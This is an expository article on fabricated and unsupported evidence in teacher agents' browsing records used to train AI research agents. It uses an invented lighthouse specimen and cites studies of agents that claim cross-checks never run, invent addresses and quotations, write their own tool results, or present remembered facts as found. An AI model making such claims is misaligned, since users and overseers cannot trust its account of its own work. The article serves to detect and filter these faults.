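# Fabricated and unsupported evidence in the browsing records used to train AI research agents

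## What a teacher's browsing record contains and what can be false in it

A research agent is a language model that answers questions over many steps using tools, usually a web search engine and a page reader. Developers often train such an agent to imitate a stronger model, the teacher. They record the teacher's attempts at a large set of questions, discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and train a second model, the student, to reproduce the rest. This is a form of distillation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists advantages of distillation including cheaper deployment and access to abilities otherwise found only in closed commercial models.

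A teacher can reach the right answer and still write that it read a page it never opened or confirmed a date it never rechecked. These false statements stay in the saved record, and the student trains on them along with the rest.

### From a question to a training example

The process starts with questions whose answers the developers already know. *Iris* (2026), the AllSpark Team's report on its search agents, describes a recent method for producing them. A program follows links between web pages, builds a question from several connected facts, and replaces each name in the question with a description so that an agent can't search for the name. The team keeps a question only if a reference model fails on it without tools and succeeds when given the supporting material. This test makes it likely that finding the answer requires research, but a teacher can still add side facts from memory.

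The teacher receives the question without the answer and works in a loop, which the literature calls ReAct. At each step it writes some reasoning and issues a tool call. The harness (the program that runs the model) executes the call and adds the tool output to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the teacher writes a final answer. Grouped by step, the whole record, or trajectory, is

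$$(r_1, a_1, o_1),\ (r_2, a_2, o_2),\ \dots,\ (r_n, a_n, o_n),\ (r_{n+1}, \hat{y})$$

where $r_t$ is the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ the tool call (the "action"), $o_t$ the tool output (the "observation") and $\hat{y}$ the final answer. The teacher writes every $r$, every $a$ and $\hat{y}$. The environment writes every $o$. The harness can also keep a log of which calls ran, with what arguments and what output. If the teacher types something into its reasoning that looks like a search result, the trajectory contains it and the log does not.

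Developers usually sample several attempts at each question, sixteen in the case of Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, and then apply the correct-answer filter, the usual form of what machine-learning papers call rejection sampling. In *Iris* the filter is a product of two conditions, which in simplified notation reads:

$$\text{keep} = F \times J(q, \hat{y}, y^*)$$

Each factor is either 1 or 0. $F$ is 1 if the attempt finished properly. $J$ is 1 if a language model judges that the answer $\hat{y}$ to the question $q$ matches the reference answer $y^*$. The model is given only the question and the two answers, not the reasoning or the tool outputs, so two trajectories with the same final answer get the same verdict even if only one of them contains fabricated research.

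Most recipes add further filters. *SearchArt* (2026) drops trajectories with fewer than 3 or more than 100 turns, more than 20% failed tool calls, a reply in the wrong language, or repetitive reasoning. None of these filters checks a statement against a tool output. *Iris* goes further and has a judge examine individual turns, because a correct trajectory can still contain a bad one, such as a redundant search or reasoning that does not fit the next action. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older recipe, does list the absence of hallucinations among its rules. Applying such a rule requires first deciding which text a claim has to match.

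### Where the loss falls

The surviving trajectories go into supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training program cuts each trajectory into tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, and adjusts the student so that it assigns a higher probability to the teacher's next token, given everything before it. Following Wu and colleagues, the quantity to minimise for one trajectory is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i} \sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

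Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, $p_\theta$ is the student's probability and $m_i$ is a mask. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026), a recipe for search agents that also handle images, sets $m_i = 1$ for the model's own thoughts, tool calls and answer, and $m_i = 0$ for the question and the tool outputs. The student therefore reads the tool outputs as context but is not trained to predict them. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives the usual reason for this, that external tools produce those tokens and the agent will never have to.

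This loss does not depend on whether a statement is true, so it also trains the student on the teacher's false statements. Suppose the teacher wrote "I cross-checked this in two other sources" and no such calls ran. Every token of that sentence has $m_i = 1$, so SFT makes the student more likely to claim cross-checks after a context that contains none. A token of that sentence adds about 0.69 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. The less likely the student was to write the sentence, the more strongly training pushes it to do so. A false statement inside a web page has $m_i = 0$ and becomes a target only if the teacher repeats it.

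There are exceptions to the masking. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained agents for command-line work, not web research, on the tool outputs as well:

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{i \in A} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in O} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{|A| + \lambda |O|}$$

$A$ is the set of the teacher's tokens and $O$ is the set of tool-output tokens. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary loss, and the default is $\lambda = 1$. The sum includes the teacher's tokens at every value of $\lambda$, so any false claim about evidence in them is still a training target.

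A model that imitates a teacher's records can learn more than the teacher's answers. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists other things the records can pass on, including tool use, how a model expresses uncertainty, and when it stops working on a task.

### A specimen trajectory

This example and its names are invented. The question is "In what year was the lighthouse designed by the engineer of the Corvane swing bridge first lit?" The reference answer is 1907.

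| Step | Tool call | Tool output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: "Corvane swing bridge engineer" | Page A, "Register of Movable Bridges". Snippet: "Corvane swing bridge. Engineer: Tobias Renwick." |
| 2 | Open page A | "Tobias Renwick designed the Corvane swing bridge, which opened in 1894. He afterwards joined the coast lights office." |
| 3 | Search: "Tobias Renwick lighthouse" | Page B, "Skerrow Point Light". Snippet: "Renwick's tower at Skerrow Point." Page C, "Renwick Family Papers". Snippet: "Includes letters about the lens for Skerrow Point." |
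| 4 | Open page B | "Renwick's tower at Skerrow Point showed its first light on 3 October 1907, after two winters of delay. The tower stands 31 metres high." |
| 5 | None | None. The teacher writes its closing reasoning and the answer: 1907. |

The answer matches, so the trajectory passes the filter. In step 5 the teacher also makes seven statements about its evidence.

A claim is one checkable statement in the teacher's reasoning or answer. A claim is unsupported if the teacher presents it as found or checked but nothing in the log up to that point supports it, even if it is true. An unsupported claim contains fabricated evidence if it refers to a page, quotation, result or check that does not exist in the log. A claim is misattributed if the cited page does not support it but another retrieved page does.

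| | The teacher's words | Label |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Renwick's family papers include letters about the lens for Skerrow Point (page C)." | Supported, by a snippet only |
| S2 | "The harbour board's notice of the lighting is at harbourboard/notices/1907-14." | Fabricated evidence |
| S3 | "Page B states that the tower 'showed its first light on 3 October 1907, after two winters of storms'." | Fabricated evidence |
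| S4 | "I cross-checked this in two other sources." | Fabricated evidence |
| S5 | "I also found that Renwick was born in 1858." | Unsupported claim |
| S6 | "According to page A, the tower stands 31 metres high." | Misattribution |
| S7 | "The light came thirteen years after the bridge." | Supported, by inference |

S1 cites a page that the teacher never opened. It passes because it repeats what the snippet states and goes no further.

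The address in S2 appears in no search result and on no opened page. It looks plausible because harbour boards do publish notices, but the label would apply even if a page existed there, since the teacher never saw that page during this attempt. The label would not apply if the teacher had guessed the address and opened it successfully, because the log would then contain the call and the page. The *Iris* harness has a guard for agents that supply the address of a blocked page from memory, so its builders planned for this kind of guessing. Auditors of finished reports often have no log and must work from the address alone, so *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts dead links into stale ones, which once led to a page, and invented ones. With a teacher's full log, an auditor can simply check whether the address came up during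 the attempt.

The quotation in S3 differs from page B by one word. The date is right and the final answer does not depend on that word, but a quotation should match its source exactly, and no tool output contains this wording. The change also makes storms the cause of the delay, which page B does not say, so the claim would be unsupported even without the quotation marks.

S4 describes an action, so its label depends on something missing from the log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) distinguishes between checking for a particular tool call and judging broader claims about behaviour. A program can establish that a call is absent by going through all the recorded calls, but a person or model has to interpret the record to judge the broader claims. "Cross-checked" falls between the two, because it could mean that the teacher compared pages it already had. The specimen doesn't support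 that reading either, because neither page A nor the snippet for page C gives a date for the light.

Real trajectories contain the same fault. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the title of an essay by a historian who gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A helper agent reported that it had searched comprehensively and found a historian who matched. The visible trajectory contains no tool calls by that helper, and several of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report, added that it had verified the remaining conditions, and gave the correct title.

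That example also shows that calling a check fabricated depends on what the log contains. If a helper's calls go to a separate file and that file is missing, nobody can tell an invented check from an unrecorded one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with emails that an agent sends. A storage migration had destroyed the server log, so the verdict on one email was "undecidable", and the paper reported the lost log as a separate finding. The same verdict suits a claimed check in a teacher's record with gaps, because the check is unsupported but only a complete log could show that it was fabricated.

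Even if Renwick's birth year in S5 is correct and the teacher learned it in training, the sentence is faulty because "I also found" presents a remembered fact as something found while browsing. The sentence names no page or quotation, so it counts as an unsupported claim rather than fabricated evidence. The teacher could have written "From memory, Renwick was born in 1858" without fault.

The height in S6 is correct and appears on page B, but S6 cites page A, which has nothing about it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) use "misattribution" in the same sense in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, but they use "fabrication" more broadly, for any claim that the recorded evidence doesn't support, including S5.

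S7 subtracts 1894 on page A from 1907 on page B. No page contains the number thirteen, and none needs to.

### Borderline cases

Many sentences in a trajectory make no factual claim. "Perhaps the light is further north" is a guess, and a name inside a search query asserts nothing. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to leave tentative ideas, failed searches and recovered mistakes unmarked. A labeller who marks these will flag ordinary exploration. Whether a claim is supported also depends on when the teacher makes it. If the teacher had written "page B gives 1907" in step 3, before opening the page, the claim would have been unsupported at that point, even though step 4 confirms it. The student trains on each token given only what came earlier, so later evidence does not make the example sound.

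**Snippet or full page.** A snippet is a tool output and supports only what it states, not claims about the rest of the page. It also does not support "I read the family papers", which would turn S1 into fabricated evidence. Wang and colleagues class snippet-based support as "weak", between "direct" and "missing", and use a further class, "conflicting", for claims that the evidence contradicts. Keeping snippet support separate from full-page support seems wise. Li and colleagues report that on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, the *OpenResearcher* runs gave a correct answer 61.84% of the time when a document with the needed evidence appeared in the search results, and 86.72% when the agent opened one. These figures are for answers, not individual claims, and opening the right page may partly be a sign that a run was already going well.

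The "full page" in a record may be a summary. In *WebDancer*, the search tool returns ten titles with snippets, and the page reader returns extracted evidence and a summary, written by another model. *Iris* also gives its agents summaries in place of raw pages. If the summariser makes a mistake and the teacher repeats it, the claim matches the tool output but not the page. The error is then the tool's, and the teacher's claim counts as supported. Quotations are harder to judge, because the teacher may accurately quote words that appear only in the summary. To sort out such cases later, a builder has to store the raw page with the summary.

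Common knowledge, such as the fact that lighthouses stand near water, does not need a search result. The definition already excludes most such statements because it covers only what the teacher presents as found or checked. Background knowledge can also serve as a step in an inference, but it should not supply the fact that determines the answer. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing failed searches, counts "memory-based completion" and guessing as typical forms of unsupported answer. Some cases between these two uses of background knowledge remain unclear under any definition, because readers differ on what counts as common knowledge.

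**Inference.** The standard test comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A source *P* supports a statement *s* if a typical listener would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In one of the paper's examples, the source gives the running times of the three "Lord of the Rings" films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the paper treats the case as difficult because the listener must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. S7 is easier because both dates are in the log and anyone can redo the subtraction. A workable rule is to accept an inference when every particular fact it uses is in the log and a reader would grant the remaining step without looking anything up.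 If the teacher had written "page B notes that the light came thirteen years after the bridge", the claim would fail because it credits the teacher's own arithmetic to the page.

**Evidence that has dropped out of view.** Long searches fill a model's context window, so many harnesses summarise, prune or wipe the earlier text. Suppose a harness deletes page B from the context and the teacher gives the page's date twenty steps later. The log still contains the page, so the claim is supported and the teacher did not invent it. But *Iris* computes the loss on each turn given the "visible history", the text that the harness actually showed the agent at that moment. If the date is missing from that text, the student learns to produce a date without evidence, just as it would from an invented date. Such claims need a separate label, such as "supported by the log but absent from the visible context".

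*WebDancer* has a mismatch in the other direction. For its long-reasoning data, the harness hid the teacher's earlier thoughts from the teacher but kept them in the saved trajectory, so the student sees reasoning that the teacher could not see when it wrote the next step. This does not change any label, because the earlier reasoning is the teacher's own writing, and repeating a claim does not support it.

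### Correct, true and supported

Correctness, truth and support are easy to confuse. An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer, a claim is true if it matches the world, and a claim is supported if the log contains evidence for it. The specimen's answer is correct, but that doesn't show whether S1 to S7 are true or supported. A fact-checker with an encyclopedia but no log would pass S5, because Renwick was born in 1858, and would also pass the height in S6. The same fact-checker could do little to check S4, which is a statement about the teacher's own conduct.

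*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested separately whether a model's answers were correct and whether they were supported. The tasks were small artificial tables with one field missing. The instructions explained that a missing value meant "unknown", and a single tool call would have supplied it. In 64 cases where the answer depended on the missing field, the model Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer without support 21 times. Ten of these answers were wrong and eleven were right by accident. A filter for correct answers would have kept those eleven as good examples. The split is nearly even because Bronder completed each table in two ways, one that made the guess right and one that made it wrong, so it doesn't show how often lucky guesses occur on the web. The method does carry over, and its rule for spotting an unsupported claim uses only the information the model could see, not the correct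 answer.

A claim can also be false even when the log supports it. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a user asks how many documents in an archive date from 1920. The search tool lists twenty, with a notice that these are the first twenty of 4,772, and the assistant answers that there are exactly twenty. Three models that checked the answer against this output all rejected it. If the tool had presented those twenty entries as the complete list, the log would have fully supported the same false answer. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left factual truth out of their test and treated source quality as a separate matter. If a teacher accurately reports an outdated page and so gets the answer wrong, the filter deletes the record, but it keeps the specimen above, in which five of the seven statements are faulty.

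A page can support a claim in this sense even if the teacher didn't use it to reach the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied systems that answer from retrieved passages and found that a model may answer from what it already believes and then attach a passage that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalization and estimated that it accounts for up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the work with an added control and estimated about one citation in seven on questions drawn from Wikipedia. The log would look the same whether the teacher learned the year 1907 from page B or already knew it and opened the page only for show. The difference matters less for imitation training than for a study of the teacher's honesty, because the student sees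 a page followed by a claim that fits it either way.

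## How a teacher reaches a correct answer with evidence it never gathered

Some records are faulty because the teacher can produce the year 1907 without searching and opens a page without relying on it. Four other causes come from how developers collect the records: how the harness reads the teacher's output, whether the teacher is shown the answer, who writes the reasoning, and what happens to old search results. Developers can make all five less common before they filter any records.

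### The teacher knows or guesses the answer first

A large language model is trained on much of the public web, so it often has a candidate answer before its first search. A teacher that remembers Skerrow Point can search for that name straight away, then present the answer as if the search had led to it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) studied a similar behavior on BrowseComp-Plus by measuring how often evidence supporting the right answer appeared in an agent's reasoning or final answer within three rounds of being retrieved. For the four models tested, the rate was between 24.7% and 32.2%. The agents mostly started from their own hypotheses and searched for support. A low rate does not prove fabrication, since an agent may use the evidence after those three rounds.

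On the open web, it is hard to tell whether an agent's right answer came from memory, luck or evidence it did not mention. Bronder's artificial tables, each with one field missing, remove that doubt. The model must either name the one candidate of five that qualifies or reply that the table does not establish one. Bronder assigned two possible values to the missing field, one that leaves a single qualifying candidate and one that makes "not established" the correct reply. The tables can't have been in the model's training data, so if it names the right candidate without calling the tool for the missing value, it made a lucky guess.

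The model was correct in 54 of the 64 cases that needed the missing field. Eleven of those correct answers were lucky, so they made up about a fifth of what a filter for correct answers would have kept. In one trace, the model noted that the missing field could change the result, then treated it as a "no" and answered anyway. Bronder also read 34 traces from a larger run and classed six as stating the likely result of a check that the model had declined to run. Stating such a result is very close to fabricating evidence, but Bronder did not keep the coding record and treats the count as qualitative.

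The larger run had two attempts at each of 256 prompts. Qwen3-32B gave an unsupported definite answer in 33 of the 512 attempts. These came from 31 prompts, and for 29 of those prompts only one of the two attempts was faulty. Gemma 4, under its own fixed setup, called the tool in all 512 attempts and never made an unsupported claim. Results from two models on artificial tables are weak evidence about rates in web research. But they do suggest comparing candidate teachers before collecting any data, and sampling several attempts per question, because a question with a faulty attempt may also have a clean one.

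Bronder also tested a program that fetched the missing field whenever the model gave a definite answer that the field could overturn, then let the model continue. In the 64-case experiment, this corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven lucky ones, which now had support. In the larger run, an extra turn that carried no information changed none of the 33 unsupported claims, so a harness that merely asks the teacher to reconsider may achieve little. Sending the teacher back for the missing evidence is more promising, but Bronder's program could detect the gap only by trying every possible value of one field, which no program can do for an open web question.

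Sang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAtlas*, looked for agents' use of prior knowledge in real web searches. They turned each trajectory into a graph whose nodes are the search queries and the final answer. An edge means that text retrieved by one query contributed to a later query or to the answer. Content with no visible source gets an edge from a separate "prior knowledge" node. So does a visited page whose address matches no search result, because the agent probably constructed the address itself. In 100 hand-annotated graphs, 656 of 7,432 edges (8.8%) came from prior knowledge. Such an edge can lead to a search query rather than a claim, so 8.8% is not the rate of unsupported claims.

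The same researchers scored 1,350 trajectories from five agents on how well the evidence supported the answer, then audited 100 in which the score didn't match the answer's correctness. Of these, 68 had a high score and a wrong answer. The other 32 had a low score and a correct answer. Some of these scored low because the agent had searched far more than it needed to, and a smaller group because it had relied on unverified prior knowledge that happened to be right. The audit covered only mismatches, so it can't show how often agents rely on prior knowledge in this way.

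In one record that ended in a wrong answer, an agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and Silk Sonic. It kept collecting facts about them even though it had retrieved others that contradicted the question. A filter for correct answers would delete this record only because the guess was wrong.

The usual precaution is to screen the questions. *Iris* drops those that a reference model can answer without tools. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removed test questions that agents answered correctly within three attempts without searching. For training data, the screening should test the teacher itself several times, since a strong teacher may know answers that the reference model does not. Screening won't stop a teacher from guessing halfway through a search, once a few facts have narrowed the options.

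### The tool call never runs

In a ReAct loop, the model should stop after writing a tool call so that the harness can run it. But language models continue text, and a search call is normally followed by a result, so the model may write the result itself. Harnesses usually prevent this with a stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 agents with simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. The test harness let a model keep writing after a tool call. If a completion (one uninterrupted stretch of model output) contained a line beginning "Final Answer:", the harness accepted that line and ignored any tool call above it. A model could therefore write a call to the weather service, make up a temperature, and finish the task without the call ever running.

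Some traces reported a tool result although no call had run. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5%, the highest, for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Among the proprietary models, 469 traces contained no executed call, and in 462 of them the model had written a call and a final answer in the same completion. Not all of these traces contained an invented result, since some models refused or only stated what they intended to do.

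These percentages come mostly from older models using simulated tools, so they do not predict what a current teacher would do on the web. They are also lower bounds, because Gurram's rule for detecting fabrication missed roughly a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. In a small pilot, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and then with real ones, including web search. The share of confident answers without a successful tool call was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, so simulation alone probably does not explain the problem.

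The interface greatly affects how often a model calls its tools. With native function calling, where the model issues calls in a dedicated format instead of ordinary text, Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 93.5% of traces, compared with 61% in Gurram's text-based harness. Builders who keep a text format can set a stop sequence and reject any completion that contains both a call and an answer. Alternatively, the harness can run the call and discard whatever the model wrote after it, but it must also delete that text from the saved trajectory, or the student will train on the invented result.

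### The teacher has seen the reference answer

A teacher fails some questions however often it tries, and these are often the questions that developers most want in the training set. Developers can show the teacher the answer and ask for a derivation, as *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) does when every ordinary attempt has failed. Its prompt includes the answer as a "silent validation signal" and an instruction to write a natural derivation. The method keeps the result if the final answer is correct, which is a very weak test because the teacher has already seen the answer.

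*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave its teacher model, Qwen3-32B, the reference answers to competition mathematics problems in two ways. The teacher first made 30 unaided attempts at each problem. If fewer than 15 succeeded, it tried again with the answer in the prompt. If at most one succeeded, the researchers also took failed attempts and looked for the point in the first third of the reasoning where the model's uncertainty rose most sharply. They went back one step from there and had the teacher continue with the answer in view.

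They knew that this invites shortcuts, such as reasoning that jumps to the known answer without deriving it. To find them, they computed a suspicion ratio for each step $s_t$ of the reasoning:

$$R_t = \frac{\text{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\text{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\leq t}) + \epsilon}$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the step is under the teacher model given the earlier steps. The denominator is the model's remaining uncertainty about the answer $a$ after the step, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. A step scores high if it is hard to predict from the earlier steps but leaves little uncertainty about the answer. The researchers found the highest score in each trajectory, ignoring the last two steps, and discarded the fifth of trajectories where that score was highest.

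GPT-5.4 then judged 30 randomly chosen trajectories from each source. It counted a trajectory as problematic if the reasoning contained a substantive error or relied on the given answer instead of deriving it.

| Source of the trajectories | Invalid reasoning | Shortcut from the answer | Problematic, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided attempts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer in the prompt, before filtering | 3 | 2 | 5 |
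| Answer in the prompt, after filtering | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repaired attempts, before filtering | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Repaired attempts, after filtering | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Trajectories the filter rejected | 7 | 10 | 17 |

With samples this small, the difference between one and five could easily be chance, while the difference between one and eight is harder to attribute to chance. The teacher was given the answer only on problems it found hard, which may produce bad reasoning anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving it the answer. Of the 30 trajectories the filter rejected, 13 were acceptable.

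Teachers are probably more likely to invent evidence in web research than in proofs. The steps of a proof have to follow from one another, whereas a teacher that knows the answer is 1907 can write that a source confirmed it. The suspicion ratio would also be hard to apply to web research. Once an agent has opened the right page, the answer is nearly certain, so the denominator is close to zero and every later step scores high, even in an honest search. The student trains on the question and the trajectory without the hint, so it learns to state unsupported conclusions just as confidently without knowing the answer.

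Keeping the answer out of the prompt avoids all of this, but some hard questions are then lost or need more attempts. More attempts do not always help. In a trial on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the same teacher still had no correct solution to about 13% of the hard problems after 64 attempts.

### The reasoning comes after the actions

Some training sets combine recorded actions with reasoning that a model wrote later. In *ReCite*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that finds papers to cite in a draft. They took the tool calls and outputs from successful runs and had DeepSeek-V3 write the thoughts connecting them, which produced 2,000 trajectories. In 500 of these, they added real but wrong papers to the search results, so DeepSeek-V3 had to explain why the target paper was better. The other 1,500 began with deliberately vague keywords, and DeepSeek-V3 had to diagnose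 the failed search and refine it.

The researchers therefore staged part of each search. A check for missing calls would probably still find nothing wrong, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the thoughts to fit calls and outputs that were already in the record. The reasons given for choosing the target paper are reconstructions, written after the choice was fixed, so nobody chose it for those reasons. A plausible reason for a choice is not in itself a claim about evidence, but a thought becomes unsupported when the writer, with access to the end of the run, puts a later finding into it. In the specimen, a thought at step 3 might include the claim that Skerrow Point was first lit in 1907, one step before page B appears in the log.

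Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 had full access to the target paper's details when it wrote ReCite's search keywords and the reasoning that supposedly led to them. The researchers tested the keywords by mixing in unrelated ones and asking five language models which sets fitted the target paper. The models were right 90.6% of the time on average, which shows that the keywords suit the paper, but the researchers did not test whether someone who had read only the draft could have arrived at them.

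If a commercial teacher hides its internal reasoning, developers may have little choice but to add reasoning afterwards. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a project on customer support, faced this problem with GPT-5.5 and made the teacher write a draft, a critique of the draft and a final reply during the run. A research teacher could likewise write a short visible rationale before each call. If a developer does need to add reasoning afterwards, the writer should receive only the log up to the step being explained, without the reference answer, so that the reasoning cannot draw on later findings.

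### Earlier evidence leaves the context

*Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (2026) describes how harnesses shorten the context of long searches by summarising old text, hiding old tool outputs or rebuilding the workspace. The teacher may then have only its own notes to work from when it needs an exact quotation. This could lead to errors like S3 in the specimen, where "two winters of delay" became "two winters of storms".

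Summaries can also add unsupported claims. Many harnesses have a separate model replace old steps with a written summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that much of the reasoning in these summaries had no source in the tool outputs, and that the summariser produced such material again at every new compression. Most failed runs followed one specific entry in the summary. Suppose a summary of the lighthouse search contains the line "1907, confirmed by two sources". A teacher that reads this line ten steps later and writes "I cross-checked this in two other sources" is repeating a claim from its context. The claim is still fabricated evidence, because a model wrote the summary and the log contains no such checks.

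Agents also lose track of what they have finished. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that in AppWorld, an environment of simulated apps, summaries made agents less able to tell which steps were complete and whether they should stop. The experiments did not determine whether the cause was missing information or poor use of the information that remained. In a research trajectory, the same confusion could lead an agent to claim it had done a check that it had only planned.

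In that study, dropping the oldest text remained competitive with summarising it when the text limit was moderate. Dropping text has an advantage for training data because it cannot add false claims to the context. A builder who needs summaries can attach the source address and exact supporting passage to each entry. Another option, described in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, is to have a judge compare every entry with the tool outputs after each compression and delete the unsupported ones before the agent continues.

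### What the correct-answer filter removes

A model can answer correctly while relying on the wrong evidence. In an example from the introduction to *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly answers "Moroccan-Swedish" although it relied on the song "Love Game" where the chain of clues required "Just Dance". Yet the paper treats a correct answer as a sign of sound searching. Lin, Zhang and colleagues collected five search trajectories per question, kept those with correct answers, and wrote that this ensures real, goal-directed searching "rather than random exploration or hallucination". The assumption does little harm in their project because they use the trajectories to find misleading documents for a reading exercise, not to train a student to imitate them.

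Many imitation recipes rely on the same unstated assumption. In *AgentArk* (2026), for instance, the model that verifies answers ignores the reasoning. The effect of such a filter depends on how often attempts with unsupported claims reach the correct answer, compared with other attempts.

In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts, 30 contain an unsupported claim. The other 70 are correct 80% of the time, so 56 of them pass. The table shows results for different success rates among the 30 attempts with an unsupported claim.

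| Faulty attempts that end correctly | Faulty attempts kept | Sound attempts kept | Faulty share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 56 | 9.7% |
| 80% | 24 | 56 | 30.0% |
| 100% | 30 | 56 | 34.9% |

A success rate of 20% might describe a teacher that guesses the answer, and the filter works fairly well in this case. At 80%, unsupported claims have no connection with the outcome, so the filter deletes a fifth of the records with such claims and a fifth of those without, and the proportion stays the same. The last row fits a teacher that has seen the reference answer, and filtering makes that training set slightly worse.

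In general, let $u$ be the faulty share before filtering and $u'$ the share afterwards. If faulty attempts end correctly with probability $a$ and sound ones with probability $b$, then

$$\frac{u'}{1-u'} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that a record is faulty by $a/b$. It removes unsupported claims only to the extent that they correlate with wrong answers.

Bronder's 64 cases give $a = 11/21$ and $b = 1$, so filtering would have lowered the unsupported share from 33% to 20%. However, the study used two versions of each table, which fixes $a$ near one half by design. In Shao and colleagues' tests of question answering with search, agents trained by reinforcement learning were right 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence and 31.6% of the time with good evidence. The ratio of these rates is about 0.27, which would reduce a faulty share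 of 30% to about 10%. But Shao and colleagues had already removed the questions that agents could answer without searching, which probably lowers the 8.4%, and a strong teacher knows more than their agents did.

The relation also does not hold on every benchmark. For questions that require a chain of findings, Sang and colleagues recorded whether the final answer relied directly on unsupported prior knowledge. They then measured how well the absence of such reliance separated correct runs from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.707 on 150 questions from the BrowseComp benchmark and 0.490 on 25 questions from another, DeepSearchQA. A filter based on this signal could have helped identify correct runs on BrowseComp, but not in the small DeepSearchQA sample.

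Most of the faults in the specimen could never affect the outcome. The invented notice, the altered quotation and the remembered birth year play no part in reaching 1907, so $a$ and $b$ should be about equal for claims like these. A better teacher makes the problem worse in one respect. It knows more answers, so a missing search is less likely to make it answer incorrectly, and $a$ comes closer to $b$.

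On very hard questions, repeated sampling can produce more lucky guesses than answers based on evidence. Suppose a teacher finds real evidence in 2% of its attempts and always answers those correctly, but guesses in the other 98% with a 5% chance of being right. Lucky guesses then make up 4.9% of all attempts and evidence-based answers 2%, so about 71% of the records that pass are guesses. Attempts in which the teacher admits it could not establish the answer are discarded because they do not match the reference answer.

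All of this assumes that the filter recognises correct answers, but a crude comparison may not. Gurram found that a check for a few matching words from a reference text passed 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers, whereas a validator that compared the answers with the tool results passed 5.6%. The references in that benchmark described the task rather than giving the answer, so an invented forecast could pass by mentioning the right city.

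Some recent recipes check the teacher's evidence as well as its answer. *AREX* (2026), a recipe for research agents, requires that the final answer can be reconstructed from the evidence the teacher collected, which excludes correct guesses. It also discards trajectories with unsupported claims or references.

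## Checking cited pages, quotations and claimed actions against the log

A program can find many unsupported claims by checking whether a cited page, a quoted sentence or a claimed search appears in the log before the teacher mentions it. These checks take little enough computation to run on every record, and they give the same result each time. They miss claims that the teacher words loosely, so a human reader or a judge (a language model that decides whether a text supports a claim) still has to check those.

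### The lookup procedure

The log needs to record each tool call's step number, tool name, arguments, full output and outcome. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes: the call finished normally, the tool ran and returned an error, the tool rejected the call before running it, or the tool crashed partway. Only a call that finished normally can support a claim that an action succeeded. In web research, a page reader that returns "access denied" has not opened the page.

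The program first builds an index from the log and then checks each claim against it.

```
INDEX: for each call in the log, at step t
    save t, tool, arguments, outcome, output in CALLS
    for each address u in the output:  add norm(u), t to LISTED
    if the call opened a page successfully:
        for each u in requested address, redirects, final address:
            add norm(u), t to OPENED

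CHECK: for each claim at step s, using only entries with t < s
    cited page:      in OPENED -> "opened"
                     only in LISTED -> "snippet only"
                     in neither -> "not in log"
    quotation:       exact match on the cited page -> pass
                     exact match in another output -> "wrong page"
                     no exact match -> show the closest passage
    number or date:  normalise, then on the cited page -> pass
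                     only in another output -> "wrong page"
                     in no output -> "not in log"
    claimed action:  earlier successful call with the same
                     tool and target -> pass
                     otherwise -> "no such call"
```

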